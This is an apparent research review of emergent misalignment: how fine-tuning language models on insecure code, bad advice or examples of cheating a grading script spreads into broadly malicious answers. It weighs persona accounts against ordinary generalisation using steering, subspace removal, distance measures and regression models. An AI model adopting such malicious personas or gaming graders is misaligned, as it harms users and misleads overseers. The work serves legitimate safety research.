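$$M=\log p(\text{misaligned answer})-\log p(\text{decent answer}).$$

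In 69% of 75 groups of questions, a training step on insecure code raised this margin more than a step on the same code requested for a class. However, the difference was only about 7% of the rise that both shared, and ordinary chat data pushed more directly towards misaligned answers than insecure code did. Most of the initial push therefore has little to do with bad intent.

Despite the small difference, the educational-code models' answers were no less misaligned than the insecure-code models'. This weakens the link between the subspace and the persona account. All the results also come from one model trained with LoRA.

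### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Whether the same training data produces emergent misalignment can depend on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA at rank 32 or by training all the weights. The table gives coherent, misaligned answers as a share of all answers to the eight questions, so its figures are lower than the usual misalignment rates.

| Training data and starting model | LoRA | All weights |
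|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, instruct | 3.41% | 0.34% |
| Insecure code, base | 1.84% | 0.06% |
| Bad medical advice, instruct | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Bad medical advice, base | 28.5% | 21.3% |
| Good medical advice, instruct | 0.25% | 1.00% |

The insecure-code figures combine four training runs. With LoRA, the instruct model was misaligned 3.31 percentage points more often after insecure code than after secure code (95% interval 0.84 to 6.28). When all the weights were trained, the difference was 0.16 points (−0.06 to 0.47). A fifth LoRA run also showed more misalignment after insecure code, but one of the five LoRA runs showed no effect. The medical results come from single runs.

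Drake and Eberstadt suggest that LoRA has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it uses a misaligned persona that the model already has. Training all the weights can build that mechanism without using the persona. Misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, which supports this explanation. But higher ranks also trained further in the same time, and versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no such pattern. Bad medical advice may be so close to general misalignment that a model trained on it becomes misaligned even if it builds a separate mechanism.

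GPT-4o is a possible counterexample. Costa and Vicente describe OpenAI's fine-tuning service as training all the weights, and fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o much more misaligned than Qwen. Drake and Eberstadt reply that insecure code may be closer to misalignment in some models than in others, but this is a guess because they can't measure it in GPT-4o.

The effect of the training method also appears to be reversed for lost refusals. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 100 harmless examples, training all the weights eliminated most refusals, while LoRA left them intact. The models and data differ too much for a strict comparison, but if one loss of safety caused both effects, the same method should do more damage in both cases.

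#### Erosion and persona measured together

Drake and Eberstadt include a model trained on secure code, which Giordani's case for erosion lacked. They measured how far each fine-tuned instruct model had moved back towards the base model and along a misaligned persona direction. All the models moved back towards the base model by a similar amount relative to their total drift, whether they were trained on secure or insecure code. Only LoRA training on insecure code moved the model towards the persona.

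This is good evidence that movement towards the base model was not enough to cause misalignment here. Part of that movement probably came from training without the usual chat format, which would affect every model alike. Training on secure code also moved the model further back along the refusal direction than training on insecure code did, yet secure code caused almost no misalignment. The persona result depends more on which texts are used to measure it. On a second set of texts, the instruct model trained on insecure code with LoRA no longer moved towards the persona, though it still moved away from it less than the fully trained model did.

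#### Pushing away and removing

Steering a model away from a bad persona during training can make it more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7-billion-weight model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-weight one. Steering in random directions did not raise the rate. The effect is the reverse of preventing a trait by adding its persona vector during training, because subtracting the direction causes training to put more of it back.

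Removing the direction, without pushing past zero, worked better when the researchers used LoRA to train the model on insecure code. Across three runs, 0.8% to 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% to 10.0% when they removed a random direction. In the run for which they report both rates, the model still wrote insecure code nearly as often, at 8.0% compared with 10.4%. Unlike Nadaf's experiment, this one separates the spread of misalignment from the trained behaviour. This may have been easier with code, since a model can write insecure code without acting as a reckless adviser.

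### Damage to the whole cast of characters

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, by Costa and Vicente, proposes that the model's ability to keep characters apart is damaged. Costa and Vicente present this as an addition to the persona account, but it is also a rival explanation for some of the same evidence. A model might sound malicious because it can no longer separate its ordinary character from others, even if it hasn't adopted a coherent malicious persona.

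Researchers asked four large models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and to answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered each question ten times. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% before fine-tuning to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. An index of the characters' consistency fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so most of the loss comes with fine-tuning in general.

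The size of the changes between repeated answers differed more. After fine-tuning on secure code, answers that changed usually moved by one point. After fine-tuning on insecure code, larger changes were more common. GPT-4o's highest and lowest answers were then at least four points apart in 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two after secure code and none before fine-tuning. The models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, which is evidence against a broad loss of ability.

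The differences between the characters' average answers grew by 70% after fine-tuning on insecure code, which fits poorly with the word "collapse". If the model were confusing its characters with each other, those answers should have become more alike. More extreme answers alone could explain the increase, so the questionnaire is stronger evidence that the characters became cruder than that they merged.

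Costa and Vicente looked for merging inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and calculated how many directions the differences between them effectively occupied:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Ten directions with equal variance give a value of 10, and one dominant direction gives a value near 1. A shift that moves every character equally leaves it unchanged. In the last layer, the value was 10.5% lower after insecure code than before fine-tuning, and about 7 of those percentage points were in excess of the change after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the excess was only half a point. This particular model had also become badly incoherent after either kind of code, and each condition had only one training run.

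The moral profiles are harder to explain as a simple change of character. When the original models played openly toxic characters, their scores for care and fairness fell. Most of the insecure-code models, tested without role-play, still scored high on both. These models could be playing a deceitful villain, like the inverted personas that Weckauff and colleagues found, but the questionnaire can't distinguish that from confusion.

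### Personas after benign fine-tuning

The persona account has difficulty explaining why benign fine-tuning would weaken safety. A correct solution to a mathematics problem is almost no evidence of its writer's character, so training on such solutions should not make the model malicious. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the persona changes anyway. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and other models with LoRA on mathematics, engineering, legal and security data, using six training objectives. They measured personas by how likely the model was to choose the answers that fit each trait on a questionnaire about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

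After short training, the scores mostly stayed within the margin of error. They rose clearly only after training on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, and they rose most under ordinary fine-tuning. They did not measurably rise when training penalized departures from the original model's predictions. Scores on tests of toxicity, truthfulness and bias were largely stable, so even the clearest persona drift was much narrower than emergent misalignment.

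The researchers argue that persona drift and weakened refusals are partly separate, because inoculation prompts made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing persona drift. Their summary table doesn't show this greater resistance for mathematics. Averaged over five jailbreaks and all training lengths, the attack success rate was 10.1% with inoculation and 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage they describe appears at the longer training lengths. But the table supports a separation in another way, because the penalty that prevented persona drift had the highest average attack success rate on mathematics, at 11.5%. The differences are small, and the tests used jailbreaks rather than plain harmful requests, but the results don't suggest that persona drift makes the model comply.

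The questionnaire is also a weak measure of character, since models can describe themselves inaccurately. A better test would track the toxic persona and assistant persona features as a model trained on mathematics loses its refusals. If the assistant feature weakened and restoring it brought refusals back, the two effects would share at least a protective mechanism. If refusals disappeared while both features stayed the same, the persona account would not apply to benign fine-tuning.

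### Where the persona comes from

Steering shows how changing a direction affects a model's behavior, but the claim that fine-tuning uses a character learned in pretraining needs other evidence. OpenAI's autoencoder provides some, because it learned the toxic persona feature from the base model's activations on pretraining text. But the autoencoder was trained before fine-tuning, so it can only describe later changes in terms of features that already existed. If fine-tuning had created a new direction, this method could have missed it or divided it among old features.

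Nadaf extracted the subspace from an instruct model, so it could have come from pretraining or later training. Drake and Eberstadt found that their misaligned direction already separated misaligned answers from aligned ones in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. Adding the direction to that base model raised the share of misaligned answers on 20 new questions to 6.3%, compared with 3.4% for a random direction. They conclude only that the direction predates instruction tuning, because modern pretraining data may include text written by other AI assistants.

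To trace features back to particular kinds of text, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features behind misalignment. Many of the documents they found were about fictional villains, domination and manipulation. They used these web documents as a stand-in because the models' real pretraining data are secret. Also, a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it.

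They then fine-tuned three models on the documents they had found, recast as answers to matching requests, to test whether texts that may have taught the models the persona would bring it out again. The texts did not reliably do so. The highest misalignment rate on the eight questions was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new requests and answers inspired by the same documents, training on them produced a rate of 10.4% in Gemma 3, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. The rate was 4.0% when GPT-4o-mini started from random documents, so the subject matter contributed, but so did the form of the answers or some quality of text written by a model.

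This failure doesn't rule out an origin in human writing. A web page is a poor example of an assistant's answer, and a villain's speech may teach a model how villains talk without suggesting that the assistant is one. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, which synthetic answers do more efficiently. Researchers could test whether the persona depends on such documents by pretraining two otherwise identical models, one with the documents and one without, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biological knowledge.

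## Can ordinary generalisation explain the spread without a persona?

Researchers can make a model malicious by adding a direction to its activations. That direction may be the easiest change that fits the bad training answers rather than a representation of a character, and it may affect other answers as a side effect. On this view, emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, and it should be possible to predict from the training data where misalignment appears and how strong it is.

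### Why a general change may be easier to learn

Two findings by Soligo and colleagues support this view. In 2025 they extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models fine-tuned on different datasets, as Li, Dai and colleagues describe in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). The directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. In 2026 Soligo and colleagues argued that it is easier for a model to learn to behave badly everywhere than only on the subject of its training data. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo's team compared the general and narrow solutions by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the training data with a small change to the model, and a stable one still fits after a small disturbance.

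Ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the general solution, so a comparison needs some way to force a narrow one. Soligo and colleagues used KL regularisation, which penalises changes in the model's predictions outside the training subject:

$$L_{\text{bad advice}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{other subjects}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

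Here $p_0$ is the original model. When $\lambda$ is large, the model does best by learning the bad advice without changing its other answers.

A small calculation shows why a general solution can require a smaller change to the model than a narrow one. Suppose two features can push a model towards bad advice: one with weight $w_s$, present in every request for help, and one with weight $w_m$, present only in medical requests. To give bad medical advice, the model needs $w_s+w_m=1$. If we measure the size of the change as $w_s^2+w_m^2$, the purely narrow solution ($w_s=0$, $w_m=1$) has size 1, while splitting the weight equally has size 0.5. The equal split also gives requests on every other subject half the push towards bad advice, although nothing in the calculation represents a persona.

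The same arithmetic applies to bad advice in several fields. With $k$ fields, each with its own feature, the solution that changes the weights least gives the shared feature a weight of $k/(k+1)$, which is 0.5 for one field and 0.8 for four. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields produced more broad misalignment than mechanically merging weight changes could account for. Nadaf proposed this as a test of whether the model infers what kind of author wrote its data or generalises broadly as a by-product of optimisation. But an ordinary learner that prefers small changes would also generalise further from varied examples, so the result fits both explanations.

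Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules, then looked for pairs of the resulting models in which one fit the training data better but gave less harmful answers elsewhere. The largest such difference in harmlessness, on a 100-point scale, was about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful subjects and about 4 points on 200 general questions. Varying only the schedule could have missed a narrow solution, but ordinary tuning evidently doesn't produce one easily.

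### A narrow lesson spreading without malice

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning changed behaviour beyond the case it trained, in a model that had never seen human language. The researchers invented an artificial language in which each prompt names a task and lists a sequence of steps. Every task has two acceptable answers, such as repeating the last step or repeating the first. They pretrained a small model on this language, trained it to give one kind of answer everywhere, and then trained it to give the other kind for one task on one subject.

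The model also began to give the second kind of answer on other subjects and, less often, on other tasks. Neither kind is harmful, so neither suggests malice. Narrow training can therefore have broad effects without a human-like character. A defender of the persona account could reply that the model had learned a general habit of giving the second kind of answer, and that this habit has the same effect as a persona. This reply fits the finding that more pretraining on those answers widened the spread for one hard task. But if any habit shared across tasks counts as a persona, the persona account hardly differs from ordinary generalisation.

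Askin and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary language. They wrote good and bad answers for three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, criticism and summarising), and fine-tuned models on one combination at a time. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task on a new subject than to a new task on the same subject. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the assistant tell the user what to do. A malicious character would have no obvious reason to behave worse as a tutor than as a critic.

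Some tasks may offer fewer opportunities for harm. A summary of a mathematics passage leaves little room for coherent harm, unlike an answer to a question about a risky investment. A judge model rated prompts for this kind of opportunity without seeing any answers, and after fine-tuning, misaligned answers were more common on the prompts it had rated higher. A malicious persona would also do more harm where it had more opportunity, so part of the difference between tasks is compatible with the persona explanation.

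### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues tested whether similarity to the training data predicts which questions will draw harmful answers. They fine-tuned six open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, in 12 combinations. They then took 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, and kept the 822 that drew a harmful answer from a model told to be evil.

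For each prompt $x$, they measured its distance from the training data in the model before fine-tuning:

$$d(x)=1-\cos\!\left(h_0(x),\mu\right),$$

where $h_0(x)$ is the activation at the prompt's last token in a middle layer and $\mu$ is the average activation over the training prompts. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for evil. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and averaged the scores within each group.

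Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers in all 12 combinations. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evil score averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so the pattern isn't just a property of the prompts.

Distance predicts less about a single prompt than the correlation of −0.73 suggests, because averaging 20 answers removes most of the variation that distance doesn't explain. If that variation is independent from one prompt to the next, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual prompts would become −0.72 across groups of 20, almost exactly the average ordinary correlation that Li and colleagues report. Distance would then explain only about 5% of the variation between individual prompts. Li and colleagues also chose the best layer for each combination, though the pattern held across many layers.

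Another possible explanation is that distance partly measures how much freedom a prompt gives the model. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, and they also give a model more opportunity to do harm. For insecure code, Li and colleagues found no strong relation between open-endedness and distance, so the code results are better evidence that distance itself matters.

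Zhang and colleagues used each question's activation before fine-tuning, $a_i$, to predict the harmlessness score of the fine-tuned model's answers. They projected the activation onto 150 random directions $d_j$ and used the squared projections $(a_i^{\top}d_j)^2$ as predictors. The predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fit, and activations from the pretrained model worked about as well as those from the instruct model. A question's vulnerability therefore depends partly on how the model represented it before fine-tuning. The training data must also contribute, because the pattern of scores differed between training datasets and the predictors contain no information about the data.

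Distance from the training data predicts scores poorly when the question hardly changes. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight questions from the insecure-code study, the evil scores for a question varied by 50 to 75 points on average. These changes had almost no correlation with distance. A direction fitted to the scores on the 822 prompts did better, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. The persona account does no better than distance here, because a few random tokens carry no information about the speaker's character.

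### Changing the format of bad advice

If similarity matters, rewriting the same bad content in a less conversational format should reduce the misalignment it causes. Li and colleagues turned false medical advice into computer functions. For instance, a false answer about who may donate blood became code that applied the false rule. They did the same with a dataset that can also cause emergent misalignment, made up of odd artistic tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also did the reverse, rewriting insecure code as programming advice. The code versions caused an average of 52.5% less misalignment than the conversational versions.

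Ordinary generalisation predicts this because the test questions are conversational. The persona account can also explain it, because format can change what an answer suggests about its author. A person who gives dangerous medical advice to a worried patient seems reckless, while the same false rule inside a function could be a bug. Researchers could separate these explanations by having readers judge the author's intent in each version, then comparing versions that differ in format but not in apparent intent.

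#### Do code and advice share a direction?

Changing the format also changed the misalignment directions. The table gives the average cosine between directions from models trained on different data.

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
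| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

The similarity that Soligo and colleagues found therefore holds between conversational datasets but not between conversational and code datasets. Olmo trained on bad medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.5% on the questions from the insecure-code study. The rate fell to 1.3% when Li and colleagues removed the model's own misalignment direction, but rose to 15.3% when they removed the direction from the insecure-code model instead.

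These cosines are compatible with Nadaf's finding that a persona subspace extracted before fine-tuning covers code as well as advice. The shared part captured 89% of the subspace for code, close to the 94% for sports. Nadaf compared whole subspaces, whereas Li and colleagues compared single directions. Two directions can lie in the same subspace and still be at right angles, as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are in a plane.

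The two studies also measured different things. Nadaf's subspace comes from the original model, so it doesn't show what training on insecure code changes. The misaligned models in Nadaf's main intervention experiments were trained on bad advice, not code. Nadaf also used LoRA, while Li and colleagues trained all the weights, and Drake and Eberstadt found that this choice matters for insecure code.

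One experiment could reconcile the results. Researchers would extract Nadaf's subspace from a single model, then fine-tune copies on insecure code and on bad medical advice, using LoRA for some copies and training all the weights for others. They would measure how much of each resulting misalignment direction $v$ lies inside the subspace:

$$\frac{\lVert U^{\top}v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

where $U$ is the matrix that Nadaf used to remove the subspace. The directions should come from plain-language answers of similar length, so that they don't simply record the difference between code and prose.

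Each fine-tuning run would also need a version with the subspace removed during training. If removal stopped misalignment from spreading after training on code and after training on advice, the spread from code would depend on the same persona features, even if its final direction looked different. If removal stopped only the spread from advice, training on code would cause misalignment by another route. If removal stopped the spread from code under LoRA but not when all the weights were trained, the training method would explain much of the disagreement.

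### Does the distance pattern rule out a persona?

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that had only received instructions or examples. In one comparison, an evil system prompt told the model to behave maliciously. In the other, the model saw eight evil answers to the questions from the insecure-code study before each new question. The table gives the correlation between the evil score and distance from the insecure-code data, this time on all 2,000 prompts.

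| Method | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. On average, the evil prompt produced no consistent distance pattern, but the results differed greatly between models. In Olmo, the prompt produced as strong a pattern as fine-tuning did, while in Gemma it produced a strong pattern in the opposite direction.

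The models prompted with eight examples aren't a fair comparison either, because Li and colleagues measured distance from insecure code that these models had never seen. If the models generalised from the examples, their answers should depend on distance from the eight example questions. Those questions are conversational, so prompts close to them may be far from the code. Ordinary generalisation from the examples could therefore produce the positive correlations in the table.

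The results are good evidence against a uniform switch to an evil character, since such a character's behaviour should not depend on how closely a question resembles Python code. They don't rule out a persona that appears more often in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on poisoned fish recipes gave misaligned answers about a fishing trip but not about a road trip. If fine-tuning makes a malicious character more probable for requests like those in the training data, harmful answers should be rarer for less similar requests, as they were here.

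### Overlapping features and shared attention heads

Misalignment could also spread because a model's features overlap. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so many of their directions can't be at right angles. If training adds $\delta d_i$ to the activations to strengthen feature $i$, it also changes the reading along the direction of feature $j$ by

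$$\delta\,d_i^{\top}d_j .$$

If two features have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.2, a push of 10 units along one moves the other by 2. Minegishi and colleagues applied this idea of overlapping features to emergent misalignment in 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi's team compared training data, including the answers, with a harmful direction and found that shared geometry pushes the model's output towards harm. This could explain the spread without the model inferring anything about an author. But features can overlap because they have related meanings, so overlap is also compatible with a persona made up of related features.

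Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed activations in similar ways on training prompts and unrelated test questions. They could closely reconstruct the changes on test questions from the 128 main directions of change on training prompts, with cosines of about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last prompt token. In a middle layer, a question's overlap with the training prompts before fine-tuning explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction accuracy, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. The experiments lacked a matched set of good answers, so the shared change may largely come from learning a new style rather than from misalignment.

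In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then looked for attention heads that the three misaligned models had in common. Attention heads carry information between token positions. For each of 368 heads, they copied its output from the misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations along the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five by this measure in all three models.

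They then restored the original outputs of the top five heads in each misaligned model. The misalignment rate on nine questions fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports model. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers had little effect on average. When they copied the three shared heads from one model to another, the heads kept 59% to 119% of their effect on which of two prepared answers a model preferred.

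So on this small test, the models relied partly on the same attention heads. But the medical model had written all the prepared answers, and all three models had been trained on conversational advice, a type of data for which Li and colleagues also found similar directions. A model trained on insecure code would be a stronger test of a common circuit. Even if that model used the same heads, the result wouldn't show whether the heads represent a character or a general tendency to give bad answers.

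### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

If the spread follows regular laws, one model's behaviour should help predict another's. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, with many settings. They use "persona" for any consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture, so they don't assume that the model adopts a character.

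They compared the rate of the behaviour in the trained field, $p_{\text{in}}$, with its rate in another field, $p_{\text{out}}$. The points lay close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which turns a rate into a position on a bell curve:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ maps 50% to 0 and 84% to about 1. With the invented values $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.6$, a rate of 50% in the trained field predicts 31% elsewhere, and a rate of 84% predicts 54%. If $\beta$ is smaller, the rate elsewhere rises more slowly as the model learns the trained behaviour.

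For each of 14 pairs of fields, a single line fit all five models and explained at least 90% of the variation. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a model out and predicted its results from the others, the median share of variation explained was 67% for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. In one of the exceptions, where models were trained on extreme-sports advice and tested on medical questions, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo 3 7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

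Changing the learning rate or training time mostly moved a model along the line. When the behaviour spread less, this was mostly because the model had learned less of it. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar slopes for Qwen2.5-14B. This doesn't contradict Drake and Eberstadt, who found a large difference between the two methods only for insecure code.

Restricting training to the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice, with a lower slope than for the first three layers in 48 of 50 comparisons. This may be because early layers process the input first, so changing them affects more kinds of request, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. A general account based on either personas or similarity would have to explain why depth matters for unsafe advice but not for flattery.

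### When clean data strengthens a bad lesson

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that replacing some bad training examples with clean ones can make a model more misaligned. The bad examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks by exploiting the stated grading rule, and each included an inoculation prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

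Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them showed cheating, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 6.7% on questions from the insecure-code study, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When 20% showed cheating, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary assistant prompt. These figures average three runs, each measured when it was most misaligned under the inoculation prompt, so they may overstate misalignment at the end of training.

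#### Crediting the task or the cue

The researchers explain the effect with a regression model. Each bad example contains both a task and a cue, such as the inoculation prompt, so training could credit the bad trait to either. Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{cue}}$ be the amounts credited to each, and let $\theta$ be the full strength of the trait. With $n_p$ bad examples and $n_c$ clean ones, the model minimises

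$$n_p(\theta-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{cue}})^2+q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2+a\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{cue}}^2 .$$

The first term rewards fitting the bad examples. The second penalises showing the trait on clean examples, which contain the task but not the cue. The number $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the bad ones. The last two terms keep the model close to its starting point. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is a more prominent feature than the cue and needs a smaller change in the weights.

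Setting both derivatives to zero gives $(a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}=c\,b_{\text{cue}}$. Without clean data, nearly all the credit therefore goes to the task. Clean data makes crediting the task more costly and shifts the credit to the cue. Solving for the share of the trait credited to the cue gives

$$\frac{b_{\text{cue}}}{\theta}=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)} .$$

With the researchers' illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 bad examples alone give the cue 3% of the trait. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this share to 76%. Unrelated clean data has $q=0$, so adding it leaves the share at 3%.

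#### How well the regression fits

Other experiments by Clarke and colleagues showed the same pattern. In one, a copy of Qwen3-8B told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Its activations at the last prompt token also shifted strongly towards German when the prompt contained Michael's name. Adding clean data had a similar effect on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, which surely has no personas.

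The type of clean data mattered, as the regression predicts. In the cheating experiment, replacing the matched answers with general instructions lowered the misalignment rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems lowered it to 6.0%.

The regression fits other results less well. For closely matched clean data, it predicts the strongest effect when half the examples are bad, but the rate in the cheating experiment peaked at 15.7%, with both 20% and 27% bad examples. To put the peak there, $q$ would have to be only about 0.1, even though the clean tasks came from the same dataset. The regression also predicts that bad examples alone should never produce the effect, but Gemma 3 4B learned the German habit from 50,000 number lists without any clean data.

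The results for bad financial advice also differed. Training on 1,500 examples without a cue gave misalignment rates of 19% to 25%, and adding 30,000 ordinary instructions lowered them to between 3.4% and 6.4%. When the bad examples also carried an inoculation prompt, the rate was 49% to 54% with that prompt and stayed between 3.3% and 5.4% without it. Clean data therefore confined the misalignment to the cue, but misalignment also occurred without clean data.

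The regression could accommodate this result with one change. It assumes that ordinary questions don't contain the training task, which is reasonable for lists of numbers but not for financial advice. If a question shares a fraction $r$ of the task feature, the expected strength of the trait is

$$r\,b_{\text{task}}+b_{\text{cue}} .$$

A trait learned as part of giving advice would then appear whenever a user asks for advice, but conversation would not reveal a trait learned as part of continuing number lists. This would also fit Li and colleagues' finding that conversational data cause more misalignment than the same content written as code.

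The regression treats the trait as a single quantity, though, so it can explain which prompts bring out bad behaviour but not why learning to cheat on small tasks would also make a model hostile to humans. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use archaic bird names with a user called Michael and modern ones with other users. On questions unrelated to birds, adding the modern names raised the share of answers to Michael that sounded like a 19th-century speaker from 8.1% to 71.9%. The contrast between users can explain why the change appeared only for Michael, but the model must already have associated the old names with other features of 19th-century speech.
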